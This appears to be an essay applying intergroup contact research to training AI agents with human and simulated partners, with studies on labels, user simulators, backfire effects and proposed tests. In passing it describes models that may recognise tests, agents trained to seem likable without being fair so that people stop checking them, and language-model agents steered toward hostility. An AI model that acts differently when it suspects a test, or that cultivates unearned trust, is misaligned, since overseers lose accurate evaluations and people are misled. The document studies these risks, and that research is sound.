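Weak generalization can be sound reasoning. A learner who has met only one member of a group has good reason not to draw conclusions about the rest, and a short calculation shows how strong that reason is.

Suppose an agent wants to estimate how much reward it can earn with people in general. People differ from each other, with a standard deviation of *a* points. Luck also makes each episode vary, with a standard deviation of *b*. If the agent plays *m* episodes with each of *n* people, then

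standard error of the estimate = √(*a*²/*n* + *b*²/(*n* × *m*))

The table uses invented values of *a* = 2 and *b* = 4 and always allows 60 episodes:

| How the agent spends 60 episodes | Error about people in general | Error about each partner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 person, 60 episodes | 2.1 points | 0.5 points |
| 6 people, 10 episodes each | 1.0 points | 1.3 points |
| 60 people, 1 episode each | 0.6 points | 4.0 points |

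After 60 episodes with one person, the agent has learned a lot about that person but little about people in general. Further episodes with the same person would hardly help, because the first error could never fall below 2 points. A neural network has the same problem, though it does not carry out this calculation. Its experience with one partner does not show which of that partner's habits other people share.

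Half of the experiments in Lowe's review introduced participants to only one member of the out-group. Lowe, Anujit Chakraborty and others had Hindus in India work either with the same Muslim for six days or with a different Muslim each day. Working with one person created more social and economic ties, but only working with several changed what the Hindus believed about Muslims in general, as we would expect from the table. Neither arrangement changed how they behaved toward Muslims in general.

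People can also generalize too much. Psychologists find that people tend to underestimate how much members of an out-group differ. In the formula, this amounts to setting *a* close to zero, so that a single meeting seems to reveal what the whole group is like. Lowe suggests that for someone who makes this mistake, the main benefit of contact may be learning that the group varies.

### Typical partners and visible membership

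Meeting many people does not help if the learner treats each one as an exception, which psychologists call subtyping. For example, a man who thinks women are bad at engineering can work with an excellent female engineer and conclude that she is unlike other women.

Miles Hewstone and Rupert Brown argued in 1986 that contact generalizes better when people stay aware of each other's group membership during the meeting. Later work added that the partner should seem typical of the group. Both conditions help the learner connect the partner with the group, and a good impression can't spread to the group without that connection. Lowe gives the example of Model United Nations, in which students represent their countries while they work on a common problem. In a study by Ala' Alrababa'h and colleagues, prompting British soccer fans to think of the player Mohamed Salah as typical of Muslims had some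 of the intended effect.

Marilynn Brewer and Norman Miller had argued the opposite two years earlier, saying that contact works best when people stop thinking about groups and get to know each other as individuals, because they then have less reason to use the categories later. Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio proposed a compromise in which people come to see themselves as members of one larger group, such as a team. Under this approach, an agent could call everyone it works with a "teammate", without adding "human" or "AI".

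*GroupEnvoy* tried to combine the first two approaches. Its AI speaks for several absent people at once, sometimes on behalf of all of them and sometimes by describing one member's experience. The paper argues that text is well suited to this because a designer can choose how prominent to make group membership. But participants still found it hard to picture individuals behind the group.

### What a label does during training

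A developer has to decide whether the agent sees a label that identifies its partners as human. If Hewstone and Brown's reasoning applies to agents, the label will help the agent apply both good and bad lessons equally well to people it hasn't met.

An agent might expect a new partner's suggestions to be as useful as those of similar partners in training, where one partner in five was human. If a label identifies the new partner as human, such an agent starts from the average usefulness of human partners' suggestions. Without a label, and if humans do not stand out in other ways, it starts from the average for all partners.

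| Share of suggestions that were useful in training | What the agent expects of a new human, label shown | Label hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Humans 90%, AIs 60% | 90% | 66% |
| Humans 40%, AIs 80% | 40% | 72% |

In the first row, hiding the label keeps the agent from using a good lesson. A capable new person in the second row is at a disadvantage before suggesting anything if the label is shown. This fits the earlier experiments, in which language models extended learned favoritism to labeled newcomers and boat-race learners kept choosing by color among new bots.

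Hiding the label has a drawback when the agent is a language model, although it seems safer. The model may already associate the word "human" with being slow or unreliable because of the text it learned from. If the word never appears during training with partners, that training may leave the association unchanged, and it could then affect the agent's behavior when someone says they are human. Hiding the label may also achieve little if the agent can easily recognize people by their typing errors or pace.

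A reasonable compromise, which nobody appears to have tried, is to show the label in some episodes and hide it in others, and to choose partners so that their type does not predict how useful they are, as in the unbiased boat-race community.

### Assistants that practiced on different simulated users

Finding thousands of varied, typical people for training is expensive, so developers often use simulated users. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) groups these user simulators with models that imitate websites or computer terminals, because all of them predict what an agent will see after it acts, which for a user simulator is what a person would write next.

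Whether practice with a simulated user carries over to real people depends heavily on how researchers build the simulator. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Joseph Suh and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, trained copies of one small assistant in the same way, changing only the simulated user. In each practice conversation, the simulator had a goal hidden from the assistant, such as getting a text rewritten more concisely. After up to five exchanges, two language models each scored the conversation from 0 to 10, and the average became the assistant's reward.

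The researchers made the simplest simulator by telling a language model to play a human user. They improved on it by starting conversations with a real user's message and by giving the model personality instructions, such as to be impatient. For the other kind of simulator, they further trained the same language model on the messages people had written in a large collection of real chatbot conversations, so it learned to write as users do instead of following a description of a user.

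For the final test, 283 people each worked on a blog post, a creative text or a personal statement. They saw replies from two unnamed assistants side by side, chose the better one and continued from there for at least five turns. The figures in brackets are 95 percent confidence intervals:

| Comparison | How often people preferred the first assistant |
|---|---|
| Trained with simple role-playing, against untrained | 50.6% (46.5 to 54.9) |
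| Trained with the simulator tuned on real messages, against untrained | 58.1% (54.3 to 61.8) |
| Trained with the tuned simulator, against trained with simple role-playing | 57.3% (53.4 to 61.1) |

Practice with the role-playing model did not visibly benefit real people. Practice with the tuned simulator helped only modestly, since people still preferred the untrained assistant about four times in ten. They often described the assistant trained with the simulator as more personal and engaged, and sometimes as too long-winded. The assistant trained with the role-playing model wrote complete drafts, but many people found it stiff.

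### Why role-playing did not carry over

Language models that play users tend to be too easy to work with. They cooperate and write clear, well-organized messages, while real users leave out information, rephrase a request confusingly or get annoyed. An assistant that has practiced only with simulated users therefore meets unfamiliar situations when it works with people. Engineers call this difference between the situations in training and those in use a distribution shift.

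Suh and colleagues showed the problem by pairing each trained assistant with simulators it had not met. The table gives the judges' average scores on a scale from 0 to 100. Scores are comparable only within a row, because it is easier to score well with some simulators than with others.

| Simulated user in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with simple role-playing | Trained with role-played personalities | Trained with the tuned simulator |
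|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple role-playing | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-played personalities | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Tuned on real messages | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Tuned on messages from a later collection | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained by simple role-playing improved by 20 points with its own practice partner and looked as good as any other. It improved by only 12 points with the tuned simulators and not at all with people. A developer who tested it only with its practice partner would have called the training a success. The assistant trained with the tuned simulator scored highest in every row, including those with partners it had never met.

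The disadvantage grew as conversations got longer. An assistant trained on role-played conversations that opened with real messages fell further behind at each turn when it talked with the tuned simulator, but not when it talked with the simulator it had trained with. A slightly unsuitable reply probably leads to a message the assistant is even less prepared for, and so on. Short tests with people could therefore miss much of the problem.

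Making the role-playing model larger did not help. Suh and colleagues tested this on 1,024 real conversations, with other language models judging the assistant's next reply. Assistants trained with role-played personalities beat the untrained assistant in 60 to 63 percent of cases, whether the simulator had 14 or 32 billion parameters. With simulators tuned on real messages, the figures were 68, 68 and 75 percent for 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The researchers suggest that extra capacity makes a role-playing model more fluent without making it more like a real user, but helps a model tuned on real messages imitate people more closely.

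Personality instructions improved the assistant in these automated tests, though less than tuning on real messages did. The study did not test the instructions with people. They may still be worthwhile, because the people who tested CollabBench's agent liked it better after it had practiced with simulated personalities.

In the terms of contact theory, the role-playing model was an untypical member of the group, and what the assistant learned from it did not generalize. But the study measured helpfulness, not regard for humans. Every partner played a user, and the reward depended entirely on how well the assistant served that user. The assistant never had to choose between a person and another AI, or between a person's wishes and a better score, so the results could not show whether there was a treatment gap or how large it was.

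The simulator also learned from people talking to chatbots that served them, so it may not predict how the same people would react to an AI colleague that disagrees with them or ignores their advice. Suh and colleagues add that a simulator has to stay realistic as the assistant changes, which recorded conversations cannot guarantee.

### Contact at one remove

Contact can also be indirect, and here too the results depend on how much people can interact. In extended contact, the mildest kind, someone only knows that a member of their own group has a friend in the other group. Live online conversation allows the most interaction. A review by Pereira Da Costa and colleagues, which the GroupEnvoy paper cites, found larger effects for live online contact than for other indirect kinds. Inhabiting an out-group member's body in virtual reality had no significant effect.

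In Lowe's collection, online contact had effects about 0.25σ larger than contact in person. In one of the online experiments, Erin Rossiter and Taylor Carlson had Democrats and Republicans chat about the 2020 election, while people in a control group wrote essays about it on their own. Three days later, hostility toward the other party was 0.36σ lower among those who had chatted. Lower anxiety is only one possible reason for online contact's larger effects, and Lowe recommends an experiment that randomly assigns the same groups to meet online or in person. Until someone runs it, the 0.25σ difference is a poor reason to expect text-based training to work especially well on agents, which aren't known to have anxiety that meeting online could reduce.

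*GroupEnvoy* replaces the out-group with an AI, much as a user simulator replaces human users during training. Three Chinese students in Japan discussed how to prevent conflicts in an international dormitory. The researchers put the transcript, the students' plan and their self-introductions into a language model's instructions. Small groups of Japanese students then worked on the same problem. For half an hour, nine of them questioned the AI about the Chinese students' views, while eight read a document with the same information.

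Anxiety about dealing with Chinese students fell by 1.17 points on a seven-point scale among those who used the AI, and by 0.34 among those who read. Participants' self-rated ability to see things from the Chinese students' perspective rose by 1.52 and 0.82 points respectively. With only 17 people, neither difference between the groups was statistically significant. Both groups improved on most measures, but no group went without the information, so some of the improvement may have come from answering the same questions twice.

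The researchers asked the Japanese students whether they intended to meet Chinese students, but did not observe whether they actually met any. The Berkeley study was a stricter test because it ended with real people. Training on simulated humans needs the same final step before anyone can say that its effects carry over to real people.

### A test with new people

A test of generalization should use people the agent has never met, in tasks it has never done, with the label "human" sometimes shown and sometimes hidden. For example, if the agent plans events with a partner who makes suggestions, cooperation could be measured as the share of useful suggestions the agent adopts.

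The researchers would make many copies of one agent and train them for the same number of episodes with the same reward. Some copies would train only with AI partners, some with AIs and live humans, and some with AIs and a simulator tuned on real messages. The training should include many different people, and the researchers should set others aside from the start for the final test. If the people in training are all students, for example, some of those in the final test should be pensioners or shop workers.

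Everyone in the test would work with copies from each kind of training, without knowing which is which. The people from the training episodes would take part again, so that the researchers can compare them with strangers. Invented results for two kinds of copies might look like this, with the treatment gap in percentage points:

| Human partners and task in the test | Gap after training with AIs only | Gap after mixed training | Reduction |
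|---|---|---|---|
| People met in training, familiar task | 15 | 3 | 12 |
| New people, familiar task | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| New people, new task | 15 | 12 | 3 |

The degree of generalization is then

share carried over = reduction with new people ÷ reduction with the people met

In this example, half of the improvement carries over to strangers, and a quarter carries over to strangers on a new task. Testing the agent only with its training partners would make its improvement look four times as large as it is with strangers on a new task, the situation that matters most.

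Scripted partners can isolate the effect of the label, but if the agent sees no label, a scripted "human" and a scripted "AI" are identical, so the gap in how the agent treats them must be zero. To test the agent with hidden labels, the researchers need real humans and real AIs who make equally useful suggestions at a similar pace but write in their own style. This comparison measures whether the agent treats people differently because they sound like people.

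The test would have to be fairly large. A study needs about 16 × (*s*/*d*)² people in each of two separate groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference *d* between them, where *s* is the standard deviation between people. If the share of adopted suggestions has a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting a difference of 5 points takes about 256 people per group. The study needs fewer people if each person works with both kinds of copies. The researchers would also need several copies of each kind, since two training runs can turn out differently by chance. They should register their main outcome in advance. Recent models often treat a task as a possible test, so the episodes should look as much as possible like the agent's ordinary work.

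Comparing the two label conditions would show what the agent had learned. If the gap shrinks only when the label is hidden, the agent deals better with human habits but still has a low opinion of anyone called "human". If it shrinks only when the label is visible, the improvement depends on someone telling the agent who is human. People without the label would not benefit, and another AI could get the same treatment by claiming to be a person.

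## When contact does harm

Contact can make relations worse. By Lowe's estimates, a new program has about a one in four chance of a negative effect. The cricket players in India gained nothing from playing against men of other castes. In a training population that mixes humans and AI agents, contact could harm either group. People who take advantage of an agent may teach it to be guarded, and people may learn to trust an agent that doesn't deserve it.

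### Whether bad encounters weigh more than good ones

For decades, contact researchers mostly studied pleasant meetings. Barlow, Paolini and colleagues (2012), in *The Contact Caveat*, asked 441 white Americans how often they had good and bad contact with Black people. Good contact was more common, averaging 5.0 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.0 for bad contact. But bad contact was more closely related to prejudice. People one standard deviation higher on bad contact scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a scale of modern racism, which includes the belief that discrimination is no longer a problem. People one standard deviation higher on good contact scored only 0.15 standard deviations lower.

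In seven Australian samples totaling 1,476 people, more contact with Black Australians was associated with more prejudice among people who described their contact as mostly bad. Among those who described it as mostly good, people with a lot of contact were no less prejudiced than people with a little. The pattern was more balanced for asylum seekers, since more good contact was associated with less prejudice toward them.

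One explanation is that a bad encounter makes people more aware of the other person's group, which makes it easier to blame the group for what happened. However, these studies were surveys, so the prejudice may have come before the bad encounter. A prejudiced person may take an ordinary remark as an insult, or provoke a real one.

Paolini, Gibbs and colleagues (2024), in *Negativity Bias in Intergroup Contact*, pooled 238 samples with about 153,000 people. Bad contact was more strongly correlated with prejudice (.39) than good contact was (−.23), equivalent to about 0.85 and 0.47 standard deviations. They suspected that freedom of choice explains much of this difference. People who have a good first meeting tend to come back and learn more about the group, while those who have a bad one stay away and never correct their impression. If so, bad contact should outweigh good contact mainly where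 people can avoid the other group.

The evidence for this is mixed. Paolini and colleagues tried eight ways of sorting studies by how much choice people had. Four fit the prediction, two made no difference and two went the other way. The table shows one that fit and one that didn't, with the strength of the link to prejudice in each case:

| How studies were sorted | Good contact, no choice | Bad contact, no choice | Good contact, choice | Bad contact, choice |
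|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could people decline to take part in the study? | .20 | .11 | .26 | .42 |
| Could people avoid the contact? | .19 | .49 | .26 | .38 |

The second row is the more direct test, and it contradicts the theory. But the figures for bad contact without choice, .11 and .49, each come from only seven samples, so neither row is conclusive.

It may also matter how good or bad an encounter is. *Differential effects of positive versus negative contact* describes three experiments in which an actor posing as a student from another group gave people feedback during a joint task. Making good feedback better changed attitudes more than making bad feedback worse. Surveys may therefore underrate how much good contact can change attitudes, because most of it is merely polite.

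A reinforcement learning algorithm doesn't generally give bad encounters extra weight, but the reward can have the same effect. Suppose a human partner adds 3 points in nine episodes out of ten and subtracts 30 in the tenth. The average is 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 30 = −0.3 points, so an agent that can choose its partners would learn to avoid people even though nearly all of its contact with them went well. Like the hiring program described earlier, it would then never detect any improvement in them unless the developer assigned its partners.

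### Lebanese and Syrian youths

Bad encounters are an obvious danger. It is more surprising that cooperative programs with official support can also backfire.

*Intergroup Contact, Empathy Education, and Refugee-Native Integration* (Mousa, Naumann and Scacco, 2025) studied a support program for vulnerable young people in Lebanon, where Syrian refugees make up about a quarter of the population. Public schools teach Lebanese children in the morning and Syrian children in the afternoon, and more than half of the 887 participants had no friend from the other group. The researchers randomly assigned participants to mixed classes or to classes of one nationality. Groups of about 11 met two hours a week for 12 weeks, worked on joint tasks and followed rules about listening and respect. Half of the classes also had lessons in empathy, and the other half in health and nutrition.

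Mixed classes had little effect on prejudice. About a month after the program, the researchers invited everyone to a dance performance celebrating the other group's culture. Young people from the mixed classes were 5 to 10 percentage points less likely to go, and Lebanese participants accounted for the whole difference. Lebanese participants in mixed classes were also less likely to recommend the program to others.

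Empathy lessons in single-nationality classes did better, making participants feel somewhat closer to the other group with no such side effect. But Lebanese participants who had both the lessons and a mixed class had worse results than those who had only the mixed class. Mousa and colleagues suggest that members of a dominant group may feel their status is threatened when asked to empathize with people they are used to looking down on.

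Skipping a dance performance is a mild form of rejection, and participants in mixed classes did feel more able to resolve conflicts. But the researchers had chosen attendance in advance as a measure of whether the program changed behavior outside the classroom, and attendance was lower with mixed classes.

### Hindu and Muslim campers

Arkadev Ghosh, Lowe and others found something similar at two-week youth camps in West Bengal. Lowe describes how they randomly assigned 412 boys to a camp or to a control group that stayed home. Each camp team of ten had either five Hindus and five Muslims or eight Hindus and two Muslims.

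Across the camps as a whole, attitudes and behavior improved by about 0.15σ among Hindus and 0.1σ among Muslims, and the new friendships lasted at least a year. But according to VoxDev, Hindus in the evenly split teams, who had more Muslim teammates, were less willing to interact with a stranger from the other group and less likely to endorse an inclusive national identity than Hindus in the other teams. Muslims seemed to benefit from having more Hindu teammates, although that estimate is imprecise.

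Hindu boys had more contact with the other group in teams of five Hindus and five Muslims, while Muslim boys had more in teams of eight Hindus and two Muslims. Together, the results suggest that the uneven teams were better for both groups.

Shared rituals such as singing and dancing in unison also made Muslim boys less willing to play with strangers from the other group, and these boys attended almost two fewer days of camp. The camps were mostly Hindu, and VoxDev suggests that rituals may be more fulfilling among members of one's own group.

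### Saturation and status

In both programs the dominant group reacted badly. One possible reason is saturation: people who have just spent weeks with another group may have had enough for now. In Lebanon, those who had the most contact before the program were the least likely to attend the other group's event. But saturation alone doesn't explain why the Syrians, who spent just as long in the mixed classes, didn't react the same way. Threatened status would better explain that difference, though neither experiment tested it directly.

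An agent has no obvious counterpart to getting tired of a kind of partner or defending its status, since ordinary training gives it no status to protect. The people in a mixed population are more likely to react in these ways. They have authority over the agents but may be losing their lead in ability. After weeks with a partner that outperforms them, some may avoid AI partners or quit.

If less tolerant people leave, the agent will train only with the more tolerant ones who stay. Its scores with humans may then rise because the remaining people are more tolerant. Researchers should record who drops out and why, and invite some of them back for the final test.

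### What share of the partners should be human?

The camp results raise the question of whether the groups' relative sizes matter. Anderberg, Dahl and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Diversity and Cooperation*, using German schools that assigned pupils to classrooms almost at random. Pupils played an investment game, in which one player sends money to another, the amount increases before it arrives, and the receiver decides how much to return. Native German pupils favored other natives over immigrants, and Lowe reports that this bias rose with the share of immigrants in the classroom, peaked at around 50 percent and then fell.

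Samuel Bazzi and colleagues studied a resettlement program in Indonesia and found that people integrated better in communities with many small ethnic groups than in those with a few large ones. They measured integration partly by whether people spoke the national language at home.

Economists often describe this difference with an index of polarization:

polarization = 4 × the sum, over all groups, of share² × (1 − share)

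It is 0 when everyone belongs to one group and 1 when two groups each make up half. Applied to possible training populations, it gives these values:

| Population | Polarization |
|---|---|
| 10% humans, 90% AIs of one kind | 0.36 |
| 20% humans, 80% AIs of one kind | 0.64 |
| 50% humans, 50% AIs of one kind | 1.00 |
| 50% humans, five kinds of AI with 10% each | 0.68 |

If agents behaved like the German pupils, a developer should avoid an even split between humans and AIs, or at least use several different kinds of AI. Using several kinds would also help keep copies of one model from setting the norms for everyone.

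However, there are two good reasons not to copy the number from schools. Pupils share a room all year and choose their friends, so each half of a class can keep to itself. In the usual Overcooked procedure, an agent meets one partner at a time, so it never encounters a half-human population as two rival camps. A larger share of humans also makes the agent's reward depend more on how it treats them. The school result is more relevant to large teams where humans and AIs are all present together and can choose their partners.

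To find a good share of human episodes in training, researchers would have to separate the effect of the share from the effect of the number of human episodes. In one experiment, they could give every agent 1,000 episodes with humans and add 1,000, 4,000 or 9,000 with AIs, making the human share 50, 20 or 10 percent. In a second, they could keep the total fixed and replace AI episodes with human ones. Comparing the results would show whether the share matters apart from that number.

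### Harm from staying among one's own

Avoiding mixed groups carries risks too. In Nigeria, Scacco and Warren assigned some Christian and Muslim men to computer classes with only members of their own religion, and others to no class. Weeks later, when dividing money, the men from single-religion classes discriminated more than those who had taken no class. The men from these classes were more generous to everyone, but especially to people of their own religion.

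This case may be unusual, since time spent only with one's own group had an average effect close to zero across the five experiments in Lowe's collection that allow the comparison. But the case shows how a treatment gap could grow without an agent treating people any worse. An agent trained only with AIs might learn to be very helpful to partners that act like AIs and only somewhat helpful to everyone else. To detect this, researchers need a third set of copies that skip the cooperative training. Otherwise, they can't tell whether mixed training narrowed the gap or AI-only training widened it.

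### What an agent could learn from being exploited

People don't always treat machines well. In experiments published in 2021, Jurgis Karpus and colleagues had people play one-shot games with a partner described as either a human or an AI. Participants expected the AI to be about as cooperative as a human, but they were less willing to cooperate with it and felt less guilty about taking advantage of it. A later comparison found the same tendency in the United States, but in Japan people treated human and AI partners much alike.

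An agent that learns from such encounters could become guarded. Suppose it can do its partner a favor that costs the agent 2 points and is worth 6 to the partner, who can then return the favor or not. If *q* is the chance of a return, the agent can expect

6*q* − 2 points

from doing the favor, so it pays to help only when *q* is greater than one third. Suppose 60 percent of AI partners return favors and 30 percent of humans do. Helping an AI then earns 1.6 points on average, and helping a human loses 0.2. An agent that can tell them apart will help AIs and refuse humans, including the three in ten who would have returned the favor.

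Longer encounters are one of two training features that could prevent this. If the partners can exchange ten favors and the agent stops after the first one that goes unreturned, it gains 40 points from a reliable human and loses 2 with an unreliable one. Helping a new human earns it an average of 0.3 × 40 − 0.7 × 2, or 10.6 points, so it does better by giving everyone a chance. This assumes that people are consistent, but it shows why one-shot games with strangers would be a poor way to train the agent.

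The other is a shared reward. If the reward is the sum of both partners' points, every favor adds 4, whether or not the partner returns it. The agent can't lose by being generous, so it has no reason to be guarded or to stop someone from exploiting it. People may learn that they can take an agent's help without returning it and ignore its requests. Developers may accept this if the agent's job is to serve people, but it would be a poor way to teach people to cooperate with the agent.

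### Threat among simulated agents

Contact may also matter when groups have a reason to fear each other. *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) placed 25 language-model agents, split into two arbitrary groups, in a virtual town for three simulated days. The researchers repeatedly added statements to the agents' perceptions and memories. Some statements described the other group as a threat to the agent's safety and resources (what psychologists call a realistic threat), and others as a threat to its values and traditions (a symbolic threat).

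Realistic threat increased hostile acts more than symbolic threat did, and combining the two had no further effect. Each one-unit increase in the measure of friendly or neutral contact was associated with about 37 percent fewer hostile acts in the following hour (coefficient −0.46), even though the agents kept receiving the threatening statements.

The researchers controlled the threats but let contact arise on its own. They adjusted for each agent's hostility in the previous hour and for lasting differences between agents, but something else, such as a quiet place or a shared errand, could have both brought agents together and kept them peaceful. A stronger test would schedule meetings at random. All the agents were AIs playing human characters, so the result doesn't show how an agent would treat people. In further simulations with groups of unequal size, hostility was concentrated in the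 majority, which is another reason for caution about populations with few humans.

Abdurahman and colleagues also found patterns of activity inside the model that corresponded to the two kinds of threat and to hostility. When they strengthened the hostility pattern, the average hostility of the model's responses rose from 1.6 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. Strengthening the threat patterns also raised hostility, but by less. This method doesn't require assuming that the model felt afraid. Researchers could measure such a pattern before and after training with people to see whether it weakens, which would be the closest thing so far to testing whether contact reduces anxiety in a machine.

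### When people come to like the machine

Contact can also change how people see machines. In a recent experiment in Turkey with 103 students, some met a humanoid robot and the rest did not. Those who met it took turns with it asking and answering increasingly personal questions, a method psychologists use to create closeness between strangers. Afterward they felt more positive about social robots, partly because they trusted them more. In a second experiment, with 148 people from the wider community, the conversation increased trust and sympathy compared with just being in the same room as the robot.

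An unseen person controlled the robot and its answers were scripted, so the participants' trust was based on behavior that showed little about how a robot would act on its own. Friendly contact can raise people's opinion of a machine without giving them any evidence that it will treat them fairly.

In a laboratory experiment published in 2009, Tamar Saguy and colleagues gave one group of students the power to divide extra course credits between itself and another group. Before the division, the groups talked about either what they had in common or how they differed. Talking about common ground made the groups like each other more and led the weaker group to expect a fair division, but the stronger group divided the credits no more fairly than it did after talking about differences.

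In a related survey, Arabs in Israel who had more Jewish friends tended to see Jews as fairer and to support social change less. *Intergroup contact as a predictor of violent and nonviolent collective action* (Saab, Harb and Moughalian, 2017) cites several findings that positive contact undermines disadvantaged groups' efforts to change their situation. Nils Reimer and Nikhil Sengupta later pooled data on more than 200,000 members of such groups. Contact was associated with less perceived injustice and less support for collective action, but the correlations were only about −.07 and varied considerably between studies. People who already saw less injustice may also have been more open to contact. The effect is probably real in some situations, but it is too small and inconsistent to treat as a rule.

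The harmful effect of pleasant contact could be stronger with AI, because a developer can train an agent to be likable without making it fair. CollabBench's training, for example, improved the small model's empathy more than its helpfulness. Friendliness between people is at least some sign of good intentions, but an agent may be friendly only because a grader rewarded it for sounding that way. People who find the agent pleasant may stop checking its work or see less need for rules that protect them.

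Researchers could test for this by asking people what they expect from an agent and comparing the answer with what it does:

false expectation = share of useful suggestions people expect the agent to adopt − share it adopts

Suppose that before mixed training, people expect the agent to adopt 45 percent of their useful suggestions, and it does. After training, they expect 75 percent, but it adopts 50 percent. The agent treats them slightly better than before, and their satisfaction would probably rise, but they now overestimate it by 25 points. Showing people a record of which suggestions the agent adopted and which it ignored would bring their expectations closer to its actual behavior.
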